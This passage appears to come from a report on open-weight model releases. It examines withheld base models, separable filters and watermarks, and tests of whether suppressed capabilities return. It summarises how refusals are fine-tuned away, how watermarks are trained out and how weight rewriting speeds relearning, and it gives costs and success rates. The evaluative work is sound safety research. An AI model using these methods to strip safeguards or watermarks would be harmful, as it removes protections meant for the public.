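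The more lasting benefit is probably that well-meaning developers will build safer products. A small company that builds a homework helper on a base model has to add its own safety training, and may do it badly or not at all. If it starts from the post-trained checkpoint, it inherits OpenAI's refusals. Its own fine-tuning may weaken them, but its product will probably still be safer than one that never had any. With fewer base models available, more products will start from post-trained checkpoints.

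Withholding the base model does much less to stop someone planning serious harm. A base model is often less useful for difficult tasks because it has had little or no training in following instructions or working through problems. Interconnects estimates that post-training for reasoning can raise a model's score on some tests from around 40 percent to around 80 percent. Someone who wants help with a complicated attack would therefore prefer the post-trained model with its refusals removed, which can be made from the published weights. OpenAI accordingly started from the post-trained gpt-oss-120b when it tested what a skilled attacker could do.

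A base model poses more of a risk where the text itself is harmful, such as abuse or copied books. To produce such text, a model only has to write without restraint and doesn't need to reason well. Even here, withholding the base model gives only modest protection, because Morris's version could already produce both.

### What researchers lose

Withholding the base model can hinder pretraining researchers for much longer than it hinders people who want unguarded text, because the researchers often need the actual base model, while any model that behaves like one is enough to produce unguarded text.

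Researchers studying bias need the base model to tell where a bias came from. Suppose a post-trained model picks the man in 60 percent of otherwise identical pairs of job applications. If its base model did so 75 percent of the time, post-training reduced a bias that came from the pretraining data. If the base model did so 50 percent of the time, post-training introduced the bias. The two cases need different fixes, but outsiders who have only the post-trained model can't tell them apart. Morris's version would not settle the question, since its answers might also reflect his own changes. VentureBeat reports that Arcee's raw checkpoint lets researchers study what a model of that size learned from raw data alone, and lets companies in regulated industries audit a model before adding their own training.

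Memorization is also hard to study through a post-trained model, because safety training can hide what the model remembers. *Hubble* presents eight open models built to study memorization, with 1 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them in pairs, adding book passages, biographies and test questions to the data for one model in each pair. They found that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the training set. For example, a model memorizes a password that appears once more easily when the training set is small.

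Withholding the base model also hinders research on safeguards. Qi and colleagues had to compare chat models with their base versions to show how shallow refusal training can be. Nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison for gpt-oss, although OpenAI presented the models partly as a platform for safety research.

Qwen's users have asked for the missing base models for more ordinary reasons. One user on Qwen's page for the largest Qwen3 model wanted the base version to reproduce the benchmark results the company had reported for it, check how performance grows with size, and train it for other kinds of writing, such as novels. The Hugging Face discussions for Qwen3-32B include six separate requests for its base model, opened over about six months.

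Other releases make up for some of the loss. Researchers can use Olmo 3 to study general questions about pretraining, and with its published data they can trace a behaviour to particular texts, which they could not do with a gpt-oss base model alone. But they can't assume what they find in Olmo 3 also holds for gpt-oss. A developer that wants to reduce the loss further could publish base versions of its smaller models, as Qwen does, or lend the larger ones to researchers under an agreement.

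### When this counts as withholding

Whether this counts as withholding weights depends on what the developer wants to keep from users. If it wants to protect the exact pretrained weights, perhaps so that rivals can't measure the effect of its post-training, it is withholding them. Rivals can't get those weights from either Morris's model or the restored Qwen3-32B.

A developer that publishes just the post-trained checkpoint is normally only suppressing whatever base-model abilities or knowledge it wants to keep from users. The published weights descend from the base model and probably still contain most of what it learned. A reviewer should judge such a release by how well its refusals or unlearning survive further training, and give no extra credit for the missing base model.

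Withholding the base model can still be necessary for another measure to work. If a developer deletes a module containing hazardous biology knowledge after pretraining, but also publishes the full checkpoint from before the deletion, anyone can download that knowledge. The same is true of unlearning. In both cases the developer has to keep the earlier checkpoint private, but the protection is only as strong as the deletion or unlearning itself.

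The published model may also be a different network from the one the developer keeps. Hugging Face describes Muse Glimmer as distilled from Muse, a model whose weights Meta has not published. Glimmer is therefore a separate network, and if Muse has abilities that Glimmer did not learn, Meta is withholding the parameters behind them. By contrast, the published weights would be a modified copy of any Glimmer checkpoint from before its instruction training. A reviewer should therefore ask which checkpoint the published weights came from and how the developer modified it.

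## Filters and watermarks shipped beside the weights

A developer can release any checkpoint with separable safeguards, meaning filters and watermarking steps that run alongside the model. These safeguards can work well for people who choose to run them, but anyone can run the model without them.

### Where each safeguard runs

A request can pass through three separable safeguards. An input filter checks the prompt and any uploaded picture before they reach the model. An output filter checks the result before the user sees it. A watermarking step hides a signal in the picture or sound so that a detector can later recognise it as AI-generated. If *M* is the model, *W* the watermarking step and *x* the request, the complete system returns

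*W*(*M*(*x*)), if *x* passes the input filter and *M*(*x*) passes the output filter

On a commercial service, the developer's servers run every step and the user receives only the final result. NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, the documentation for an image editor from Black Forest Labs, describes such a service, where customers cannot adjust or remove the filters against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

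Someone who downloads the weights can run *M* without the filters released with it. Casper and colleagues say that releasing external filters with an open-weight model can still be very valuable. But they leave filters out of their list of technical problems specific to such models, partly because users can disable them so easily.

### The safety checker shipped with Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, after 12 days of more limited access for researchers. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the generator's developers added the safety checker only three days before the public release.

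The checker runs after the model has finished a picture. A separate network, OpenAI's CLIP, turns the picture into a list of numbers, *e*. OpenAI trained CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar lists, so *e* can be compared with lists made from words. The checker has 17 such lists, *c*₁ to *c*₁₇, each for a sensitive concept, and it blacks out the picture if, for any of them,

cos(*e*, *c*ᵢ) > *t*ᵢ

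The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and *t*ᵢ is the threshold for that concept. Three more lists represent depictions of children. If a picture comes close to one of these, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds so that it blocks more pictures.

The developers published the lists of numbers but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words and found that all 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex. The checker let through violence and gore, including violent pictures of children. It also missed some sexual images and blocked some harmless ones. For example, it blacked out 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced his name with Joe Biden's.

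The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues accept that reason but think the secrecy did more harm than good. For instance, a company building a children's drawing app could not have learned from the documentation that it needed another filter for violence.

Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme* adds a line to the model's documentation saying that the model is intended to be used with the checker. A conscientious company can follow this guidance, but the software cannot enforce it on a computer that someone else controls.

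### Guard models for text

Text filters are often language models. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe and identifies the kind of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a reasoning model that instead checks text against a policy written by the deployer. A hospital and a forum for teenagers could therefore use the same model with different rules.

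A deployer can change a guard model's rules without retraining the main model, which is a practical advantage over refusal training. But a guard model adds computation to every request, and even a low error rate can annoy many users. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95 percent of them but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about ten of every eleven blocks are mistakes. A deployer who sees mostly complaints from wrongly blocked users has a reason to loosen the filter or switch it off.

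### Filtering as a licence condition

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers some of the company's open image models, requires users either to run content filters of their choice or to review outputs for unlawful or infringing content before sharing them. Users must also disclose that AI made the content where the law requires disclosure. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, a copy of the documentation and weights for the company's 32-billion-parameter model, describes filters that check inputs and outputs for sexual and copyright-infringing content.

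Black Forest Labs may contact deployers at random to check that they filter or review their outputs, but it can contact only those it knows about. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), revised on 26 August, add requirements for paying customers in the European Union. These customers must report usage data, such as the number of images they generate, and the company can require them to use filters that it supplies or endorses. But the terms also state that the company has "no control over your content filtering".

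Black Forest Labs requires people to accept the licence and share their contact details before downloading *FLUX.2-dev* from its official page. Unsloth republished the weights so that people could download them without this step. Its copy carries the same licence, but Black Forest Labs does not learn who downloads it. OpenEnsemble's copy of Pocket TTS likewise lets people skip Kyutai's access form.

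The filtering condition does not cover every FLUX.2 model. According to Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the two smallest come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no terms about filters. They belong to the series the company expects to be most widely adopted for local use.

### Watermarks that a user can skip

The code supplied with FLUX.2 [dev] includes an example watermark that slightly alters an image's pixels. The first open version of Stable Diffusion also came with a watermarking step. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that this step depended on a single line of source code.

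Meta released AudioSeal, a watermarking tool for speech, in June 2024. Its detector can find AI-generated passages within a longer recording, and Meta reports that it works up to 485 times faster than earlier methods. A developer of an open speech model could build such a tool into the software it supplies, but anyone who ran the model with other software would get speech without the watermark.

Kyutai withheld its speaker encoder instead of relying on a watermark. Withholding the encoder makes it harder to clone a voice, whereas a watermark can help a bank or a journalist recognise a cloned voice after someone has made it.

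### How often deployers leave the safeguards out

The best evidence concerns marks on images. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, generated at least two images with each of 50 widely used systems and looked for machine-readable marks. They counted a system as marking its images even if only some of them had a mark.

| Kind of system | Systems tested | Systems with a machine-readable mark |
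|---|---|---|
| Developer runs its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App or website that discloses whose model it uses | 15 | 6 |
| Open model running on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App or website that does not disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 |

Most developers running their own models marked the images, but most other deployers did not. Six systems used an invisible watermark from the same software library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use with their open models. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not detect this watermark in many other systems built on those companies' models. Whether images carried the watermark therefore depended on the deployment as well as the model.

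These figures show how often marks were missing, not how often someone removed them. Some deployers may have used software that never ran the watermarking step. The researchers may also have missed secret marks, and how they saved images may have stripped information from some files. Twelve of the 19 systems relied at least partly on metadata, a text label stored in the image file, which social media sites often delete automatically.

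Deployers also have a commercial reason to leave marks out. Nine of the 50 systems put a visible mark on their pictures, and five of those let users remove it with a checkbox or by paying for a subscription.

The evidence on how often people keep or drop these filters is only anecdotal, coming from one research project and one company. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) left out Stable Diffusion's checker because its many false alarms made it unsuitable for detailed image-editing experiments, but still considered it suitable for warning users. Replicate, which hosts models, says in *Safety checking* that it turns the checker on when people use Flux or Stability AI's SDXL through its website, although the checker can be too restrictive.

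### Training the image decoder to leave a mark

Fernandez and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built the watermark into the model to try to prevent users from skipping the watermarking step. Their method, Stable Signature, changes the decoder, which turns a diffusion model's internal representation into pixels, so that it leaves a hidden mark in every picture it makes. There is no separate watermarking program to switch off.

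The mark is a string of 48 bits, *m*₁ to *m*₄₈, each 0 or 1. The developer first trains an extractor, a network that reads such strings from pictures even after cropping or compression. It then fixes the extractor and trains the decoder to reduce

*L* = *L*ₘ + *λ* · *L*ᵢₘₐ

*L*ₘ = −Σᵢ [*m*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

Here *p*ᵢ is the extractor's estimate of the probability that bit *i* is 1. *L*ₘ is small when the extractor reads the chosen string correctly. *L*ᵢₘₐ measures the visible difference between the pictures that the new and original decoders produce from the same internal representation. The weight *λ*, normally 2, sets how much image quality counts relative to the mark's readability. This training used fewer than 500 images and took about a minute on one graphics processor.

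To test a picture, the developer counts how many of its 48 extracted bits match the string. An unmarked picture should match about half of them by chance. The probability that it matches at least *k* is

*P*(at least *k* matches) = Σⱼ₌ₖ⁴⁸ C(48, *j*) ÷ 2⁴⁸

C(48, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* bits match. The probability is about 3 in 10 million for 41 matches and less than 1 in a billion for 44. The calculation assumes that the extractor's bits behave like independent coin tosses on unmarked pictures, so Fernandez and colleagues adjusted the extractor to make this approximately true.

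The method detected 99 percent of generated pictures at a threshold that should wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a billion. It detected 84 percent after cropping to a tenth of the picture, and 65 percent after cropping, brightening and compression combined.

The method can also identify users if the developer gives each one a copy with a different string. Among 100,000 users, it traced 98 percent of unedited pictures to the right copy. In an ordinary open-weight release, everyone downloads the same file, so the mark shows which model made a picture but not who used it.

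### What later tests found

Fernandez and colleagues tried to train the watermark out of the decoder and found it hard to do this without visibly damaging the pictures. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, removed it with a different form of training. After they altered a watermarked version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, more than 94 percent of its pictures escaped detection, with little visible loss of quality. Their detector allowed about one false alarm in 10,000, which made it much more sensitive than one that allows one in a billion.

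The work took 4,000 ordinary images and about 14 minutes on one graphics processor when the model's image encoder was available, and about six days when it was not. Withholding the encoder, which the model does not need to generate images from text, increased the computing time about 600-fold. But six days on one processor is still affordable, and only one person has to do the work.

The training objective helps explain why the mark was so fragile. Because *L*ᵢₘₐ keeps marked pictures looking almost the same as unmarked ones, a slight change in the decoder's output is enough to remove the mark. Stable Signature removes the step that a user could skip, but it puts the mark in weights that the user can retrain. Suppressed capabilities have the same weakness.

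The mark gives even less protection if a compatible decoder without it is already public. Fernandez and colleagues used an image encoder and decoder that other open models also use, so an unmarked version was available from the start. A developer that wants to rely on a built-in mark has to add it before the first release and keep the unmarked decoder private.

Other tests have given similar results. *When There Is No Decoder* (2025) tried three methods of removing watermarks built into image models, all without access to the detector. Two worked, and accuracy in reading the hidden bits fell as low as 47.92 percent, about what guessing would give. *MarkNull* (2026) reports another method, which removes marks from finished images while preserving their quality.

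### What these safeguards are still good for

Many companies that use open models want to prevent harm but would rather not build their own filters. Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, test its FLUX.2 models with requests for sexual images of children and of real people without their consent. Follow-up tests suggested that standard moderation could nearly eliminate the failures that remained after the company's safety training, which is encouraging for companies that keep moderation on. The evaluation did not directly measure what happens when someone modifies the weights.

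Hosting services can apply a filter to models they did not make. On its website, Replicate turns on the safety checker for SDXL, Flux and all fine-tuned versions of them. An output filter examines the finished picture, so it can still catch an explicit image after someone has trained away the model's own safeguards. That person could avoid the filter by running the model on their own computer, but would lose the convenience of the service.

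Filters also help people who never meant to make anything harmful. Without a filter, a teacher who asks for a picture of a beach might get a nude, and the teacher has no reason to disable the filter.

Watermarking can also help deployers meet legal duties. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to label outputs with machine-readable marks that are as robust as technically feasible. As of 2025, this duty was due to take effect in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. It falls on whoever provides the app or website, even if they use open-source software, and not on the developer of the underlying model as such. A developer that supplies a good watermarking tool therefore makes compliance easier for small companies that could not build one.

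The presence of a watermark is more informative than its absence. Suppose half of the 1,000 pictures on a website are AI-generated and 40 percent of those have a readable mark. The detector finds the 200 marked pictures. Of the 800 without a mark, 300 are AI-generated, so a reader who took a missing mark as proof of a real photograph would be wrong more than a third of the time.

News organisations and social media sites need the detector to check pictures, but Fernandez and colleagues warn that someone with the extractor can erase a mark with less damage to the picture, or add one to a real photograph. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the extractor's weights private and running the detector as an online service with limited access.

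### Describing them in a release document

A release document should describe the model and its separable safeguards in different places, and report test results for both the model alone and the complete system. Otherwise a reader may attribute a low rate of harmful outputs to the weights when it comes from a filter that many users will not run.

For each filter, the developer should list what it checks for and what it does not, how often it misses harmful content, and how often it blocks harmless content. The developer should also say whether the supplied software and other popular software for the model run the filter by default. Rando and colleagues recommend a regularly updated public list of known failures and a contact for people who find new ones. If Stable Diffusion's documentation had said that the checker did not cover violence, deployers could have added a filter that did.

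For a watermark, the document should include the detection rate after common edits, the false alarm rate, the results of attempts to remove the mark by further training, and who can run the detector. A small change in wording can turn an accurate statement into an overclaim.

| Overclaim | More accurate statement |
|---|---|
| The model blocks explicit images. | The supplied software blocks most explicit images by default. The model can produce them without it. |
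| Every image has a watermark. | The supplied code adds a watermark. Other software may not. |
| Nobody can remove the watermark. | The watermark survived these edits at these rates. Further training removed it at this cost. |
| All users filter their outputs. | The licence requires a filter or a review. We can check only the deployers we know about. |

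## Testing what remains before release

To test whether a release lacks a capability, a developer can list the parameters in the files, measure the model as shipped, measure it again with its safeguards removed, and then train it to see how fast the capability returns. Chameleon shows why the last step matters, since it produced no images until outsiders retrained part of it.

### Checking the files

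An inventory lists every component in the download and compares the list with the release document. The parameter counts should also account for the size of the files. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI lists 114.71 billion parameters in the layers that contain the experts, 0.96 billion in attention, and 1.16 billion in the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. If the expert layers use 4.25 bits per parameter and everything else uses 16, the files should take up

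(114.71 billion × 4.25 + 2.12 billion × 16) ÷ 8 ≈ 65.2 billion bytes ≈ 60.7 gibibytes

OpenAI gives the size as 60.8 gibibytes. An unlisted component of 150 million parameters, about the size of Voxtral's missing encoder, would have added almost 0.3 gibibytes.

An inventory can correct mistakes about which components a release includes or lacks. It would have shown that Chameleon's download included the image decoder and that Voxtral's lacked the encoder. The tester should check every download format and every earlier upload, since a single complete copy can be shared with everyone. But an inventory can't show whether the parameters work, so it would have missed the damage to Chameleon's image rows.

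### Measuring the model as shipped

A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge can mean that the model lacks the knowledge, refuses to answer, or is unfamiliar with the test format. A high score can come from questions that are easy to guess. O'Brien and colleagues found such questions in WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Three language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions because their unfiltered model scored 73 percent on them and 43 percent on the rest.

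They also checked whether their filtered model scored low only because it had seen too few multiple-choice questions. They trained the filtered and unfiltered models on about 99,000 such questions, after removing any that touched on the filtered subjects. Both models gained about 2 points on hazardous biology, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap between them.

### Measuring it with the safeguards gone

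The tester can simply leave the filters off, but has to alter the model to remove its refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, did this with Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters to find out how much danger ordinary safety tests miss. For each model they calculated

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on a knowledge test

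The safety gap is the increase in effective capability from removing the safeguards. In biology, the Llama models typically answered fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests with their safeguards in place and up to 95 percent without them. Their accuracy on WMDP-Bio hardly changed, and ranged from about 55 percent for the smallest model to 85 percent for the largest. If a model with 80 percent accuracy goes from answering 4 percent of requests to answering 95 percent, its effective capability rises from 0.03 to 0.76.

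The gap grew with model size, because larger models contain more knowledge. Most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 with safeguards, regardless of size, so a developer who tested only the published versions would have seen little difference between a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

The method used to remove refusals matters too. Fine-tuning on about 50 harmful examples was enough to remove them, but fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points. A method that needs no training left quality about the same. Multiple-choice scores did not show this difference, so a tester who relied on fine-tuning and multiple-choice questions could underestimate what a more careful attacker would get from the model.

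The combined figure is only a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, because it multiplies results from two different sets of questions. A model may do well on harmless multiple-choice questions and still give useless advice on a dangerous project. Guessing also inflates the figure. A model that answered 95 percent of requests but got only 25 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, all by guessing, would score 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.24. A test report should therefore give the two results separately.

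For a withheld component, this step usually changes nothing. Someone who removes every refusal from a speech model still doesn't have the speaker encoder.

### Recovery time

The last step measures how much training brings the capability back. In each update, the training software adjusts the weights after processing a batch of examples. Recovery time is the number of updates needed to reach a set level of performance:

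*T*(*a*) = the smallest *t* at which the model, after *t* updates with method *a*, scores at least *s*

*T* = the smallest *T*(*a*) among all the methods tested

Rosati and colleagues use a similar definition, based on error instead of score. Trying another method can lower *T* but never raise it. A test can therefore prove that a capability returns within 200 updates without ruling out that someone could restore it in 100. If no method succeeds within 5,000 updates, the test shows only that these methods need more than 5,000.

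Developers have to agree on the budget in advance because, as Hossain and colleagues note, there is no standard way to test tamper resistance. O'Brien and colleagues compared ten earlier papers on recovering hazardous biology and found that the longest training run ranged from 8 updates in one paper to 3,000 in another. A safeguard that looked durable in one paper might have failed the tests in another. Setting the budget first also prevents a developer from ending the tests as soon as the results look good.

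The number of updates doesn't fully measure effort, because one update might process four short questions or dozens of long documents. A report should also give the number of examples, the processor time and how many settings the testers tried.

Recovery time also needs a suitable comparison. Rosati and colleagues taught a small language model to sort news articles into four categories, then trained it to forget two of them. It relearned those two in 252 updates on average, while a network with random weights had not learned them after 1,000. The faster recovery might come from general knowledge of language rather than from anything the model retained about the two categories, because a pretrained model that had never learned the categories needed only 75 updates. That model is an imperfect comparison too, since it was much worse at the two categories the researchers wanted to keep.

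### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would change that version first.

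OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who understood machine learning, could collect specialist data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a similar model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training software to produce a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the result with three leading open-weight models and with o3, which OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk.

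The training improved biology scores considerably, mostly by removing refusals and making the model better at searching the web. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat an approximate expert score of 20 percent. The altered model scored below the experts' 54 percent on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1.

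In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. The original model never refused the test tasks, so the testers had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Neither the altered model nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The researchers also warned against judging each release only by what it adds, since a series of small increases could eventually reach a dangerous level.

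The study also tested OpenAI's data filtering. Besides filtering out hazardous text, the company had roughly halved some other biology data. If these cuts had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology than o4-mini, a commercial model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. After Wallace and colleagues trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. OpenAI therefore had little basis for saying that the model had never learned the subject.

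This test was far more demanding than counting refusals, but it had several gaps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the testers didn't report how many examples or updates the training used, so outsiders can't work out a recovery time. The testers did not try putting the filtered documents back, which they say might have raised the scores further. They tested a near-final version of the larger model instead of the exact files OpenAI published. They also gave the rival open models no harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

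OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models, to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. One result was a new test of protocol errors based on procedures that were not available online, so a model could not have memorised them.

### A comparison with knowledge never learned

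OpenAI had no copy of gpt-oss that had never learned hazardous biology to use as a comparison. O'Brien and colleagues made such a comparison possible by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, they filtered out documents containing terms associated with hazardous biology. The strict filter removed 8.4 percent of the main pretraining documents. The lighter one used a second check to keep more harmless science in the final stage of pretraining.

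| Model | Hazardous biology, choices shown | Hazardous biology, choices hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Lighter filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the models could not compare the choices, the filtered ones scored about as well as guessing. General knowledge hardly suffered.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates on these papers, over ten times as many as earlier safeguards applied after pretraining. But each run took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and the researchers accept that anyone who can manage 100 updates can probably manage thousands. They expect obtaining good training data to be harder. The WMDP paper reports that its data and tests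 cost more than $200,000.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a summary of a paper that contained the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

The models were also weak for their size, so these results may not carry over to more capable ones. When the test showed the answer choices, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 64.6 percent, compared with 43 percent for the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues caution that their tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, because another method might work better.

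### Rewriting a model so that it learns faster

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues reported such a method and tested it on the same models. It relies on the fact that different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function but learn at different speeds.

A model with two weights shows how. Suppose its answer is *a* × *b*, the correct answer is 2, and training reduces ½(*ab* − 2)² with a step size of 0.1. If both weights are 1, the model answers 1, and one update raises the weights to 1.1 and the answer to 1.21. A rewritten version with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5 also answers 1, but one update changes its weights to 2.05 and 0.7 and its answer to about 1.44. The rewritten version moves about twice as far towards the correct answer, although questioning the two versions before the update could not have distinguished them.

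Rosati and colleagues rewrote the large models in a similar way, using a single pass through some of the weights and no training. They then trained each version on hazardous-biology questions for 293 updates. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Version | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
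| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rewriting removed the filtered model's disadvantage. Although the slowed unfiltered model had seen all the hazardous text, it took longer to reach 60 percent than the filtered model did as published. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once testers account for rewriting.

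The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. New questions test knowledge better, and on those the rewritten filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one. With only 100 new questions, that gap could be real or due to chance. The researchers sped up only the filtered model, so nobody knows whether the unfiltered one would have pulled ahead again after the same treatment. Their runs were also far shorter than the 10,000 updates that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The mathematics covers the simplest training method, and methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight may respond differently to rewriting.

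The experiment does show that recovery time can depend on how the developer happened to write the weights. In a single run with the small news model, rewriting them cut recovery from 280 updates to 25. A developer could pass a recovery test by publishing a version that learns slowly, even though anyone who knew the trick could easily undo it. Testers should therefore also test rewritten copies and report the fastest recovery.

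### When the released output contains no information

Rosati and colleagues' example of a capability that returns in one update, although the released output is always 0, needs only one weight. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is the same as *x*, and the model computes

output = *a* × *x*

The developer publishes the model with *a* = 0. The training error is ½(*a* − 1)². One update with a step size of 1 changes *a* from 0 to 1, after which the model is always right.

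A small change to the model gives the opposite result. Suppose output = *a* × *b* × *x*, and the developer publishes *a* = 0, so the model always outputs 0. If *b* = 1, one training update restores the capability. If *b* is also 0, ordinary training never changes either weight, because adjusting one has no effect while the other is zero. This second version still isn't secure, since a user can edit the weights by hand.

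The researchers retrained 14 zeroed output heads on a language model, and recovery times varied in a similar way. With the same step size for all the heads, the fastest typically recovered after one update, the slowest to recover took about 300, and six had not recovered after 500. Five of those six would have learned as fast as the others with larger steps, so a tester who tried only one step size would have mistaken them for resistant models.

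In the one-weight example, as in Chameleon, the missing part only has to pass on what the rest of the model already provides. This does not show that withheld components are generally easy to rebuild. Rosati and colleagues chose the example to disprove a universal guarantee, which takes only one counterexample. A missing component may itself perform most of the computation, like the deleted feature with 100 weights in the earlier worked network. A developer has to try building a substitute to find out which case applies.

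### A test report for an imaginary release

Suppose a company plans to publish Wren, a model with 8 billion parameters that answers written questions aloud in 12 preset voices. The company will withhold the speaker encoder so that users can't imitate someone's voice from a ten-second recording. It has also trained Wren to refuse dangerous questions about biology.

Before testing, the company and an outside reviewer agree on what counts as recovery:

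recovered share = (score − floor) ÷ (full score − floor)

The full score comes from the company's complete internal model, and the floor is what a model without the capability would get. A capability counts as restored when the tested model recovers at least 80 percent of the gap between the two. On a 100-point scale of voice similarity, the full model scores 80 and a preset voice scores 20 when compared with a stranger's, so the threshold is 68. On 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, the full model scores 70 percent and guessing scores 25 percent, so the threshold is 61 percent. For biology, the model must also answer at least 80 percent of a separate set of dangerous requests.

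The testers allow six methods for each capability, with 40 settings per method, up to 5,000 updates per run and 4,000 processor-hours in total. Some runs start from rewritten copies. The testers repeat the best run three times and use the exact files the company will publish.

| Test | Voice imitation (withheld) | Dangerous biology (suppressed) |
|---|---|---|
| Files | No speaker encoder in any format | All parameters present |
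| As shipped | Accepts no recordings | Answers 3% of dangerous requests and 68% of test questions correctly |
| Safeguards gone | No change | Answers 96% of dangerous requests and 67% of test questions correctly |
| Recovery within the budget | Best substitute encoder scores 56, a recovered share of 60% | Threshold reached after 30 updates |
| Retraining on 30 minutes of one person's speech | Scores 71 after 600 updates | Not applicable |
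| Best open alternative | Scores 62 from a ten-second recording | Scores 66% with refusals removed |

With 1,000 questions, chance can move a biology score by about 3 points, so the fall from 68 to 67 percent is too small to show a loss of knowledge. Wren kept its biology knowledge, and its refusals were the only obstacle to getting at it.

Based on these results, the company could write, "Wren refuses most dangerous biology requests by default. Our testers removed the refusals with 30 training updates, and its knowledge was intact." The results would not justify writing "Wren lacks dangerous biology knowledge".

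"Wren cannot clone voices" would also be wrong, because retraining on half an hour of speech passed the threshold. The tests would justify saying: "We withheld the speaker encoder. We tried six methods of replacing it, with up to 5,000 updates per run, and none restored imitation from a ten-second recording to the agreed level. The best recovered 60 percent. Retraining on 30 minutes of a person's speech did reach that level."

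The company should add that an existing open model already imitates voices from short recordings better than the best substitute encoder did, so withholding Wren's encoder only denies impersonators the higher quality it would provide. The statement should include the date of the tests, and the company should repeat them when someone publishes a compatible encoder or a faster training method.

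## Whether a safety framework should count refusal training as a safeguard

Wren refuses most dangerous biology requests, but 30 training updates remove the refusals. The company has to decide whether its safety framework should count the refusals as a safeguard. If it does, they could allow the company to publish a model it would otherwise consider too dangerous. If the framework counts only what the model can do after those 30 updates, refusal training has no effect on the decision to publish.

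Most frameworks reach such a decision in three steps. The developer rates the model without its safeguards, judges how much of the danger the safeguards remove, and compares the residual risk with the level it has promised to accept. Developers seldom put numbers on these steps, but the reasoning amounts to

residual risk = baseline risk × (1 − credit)

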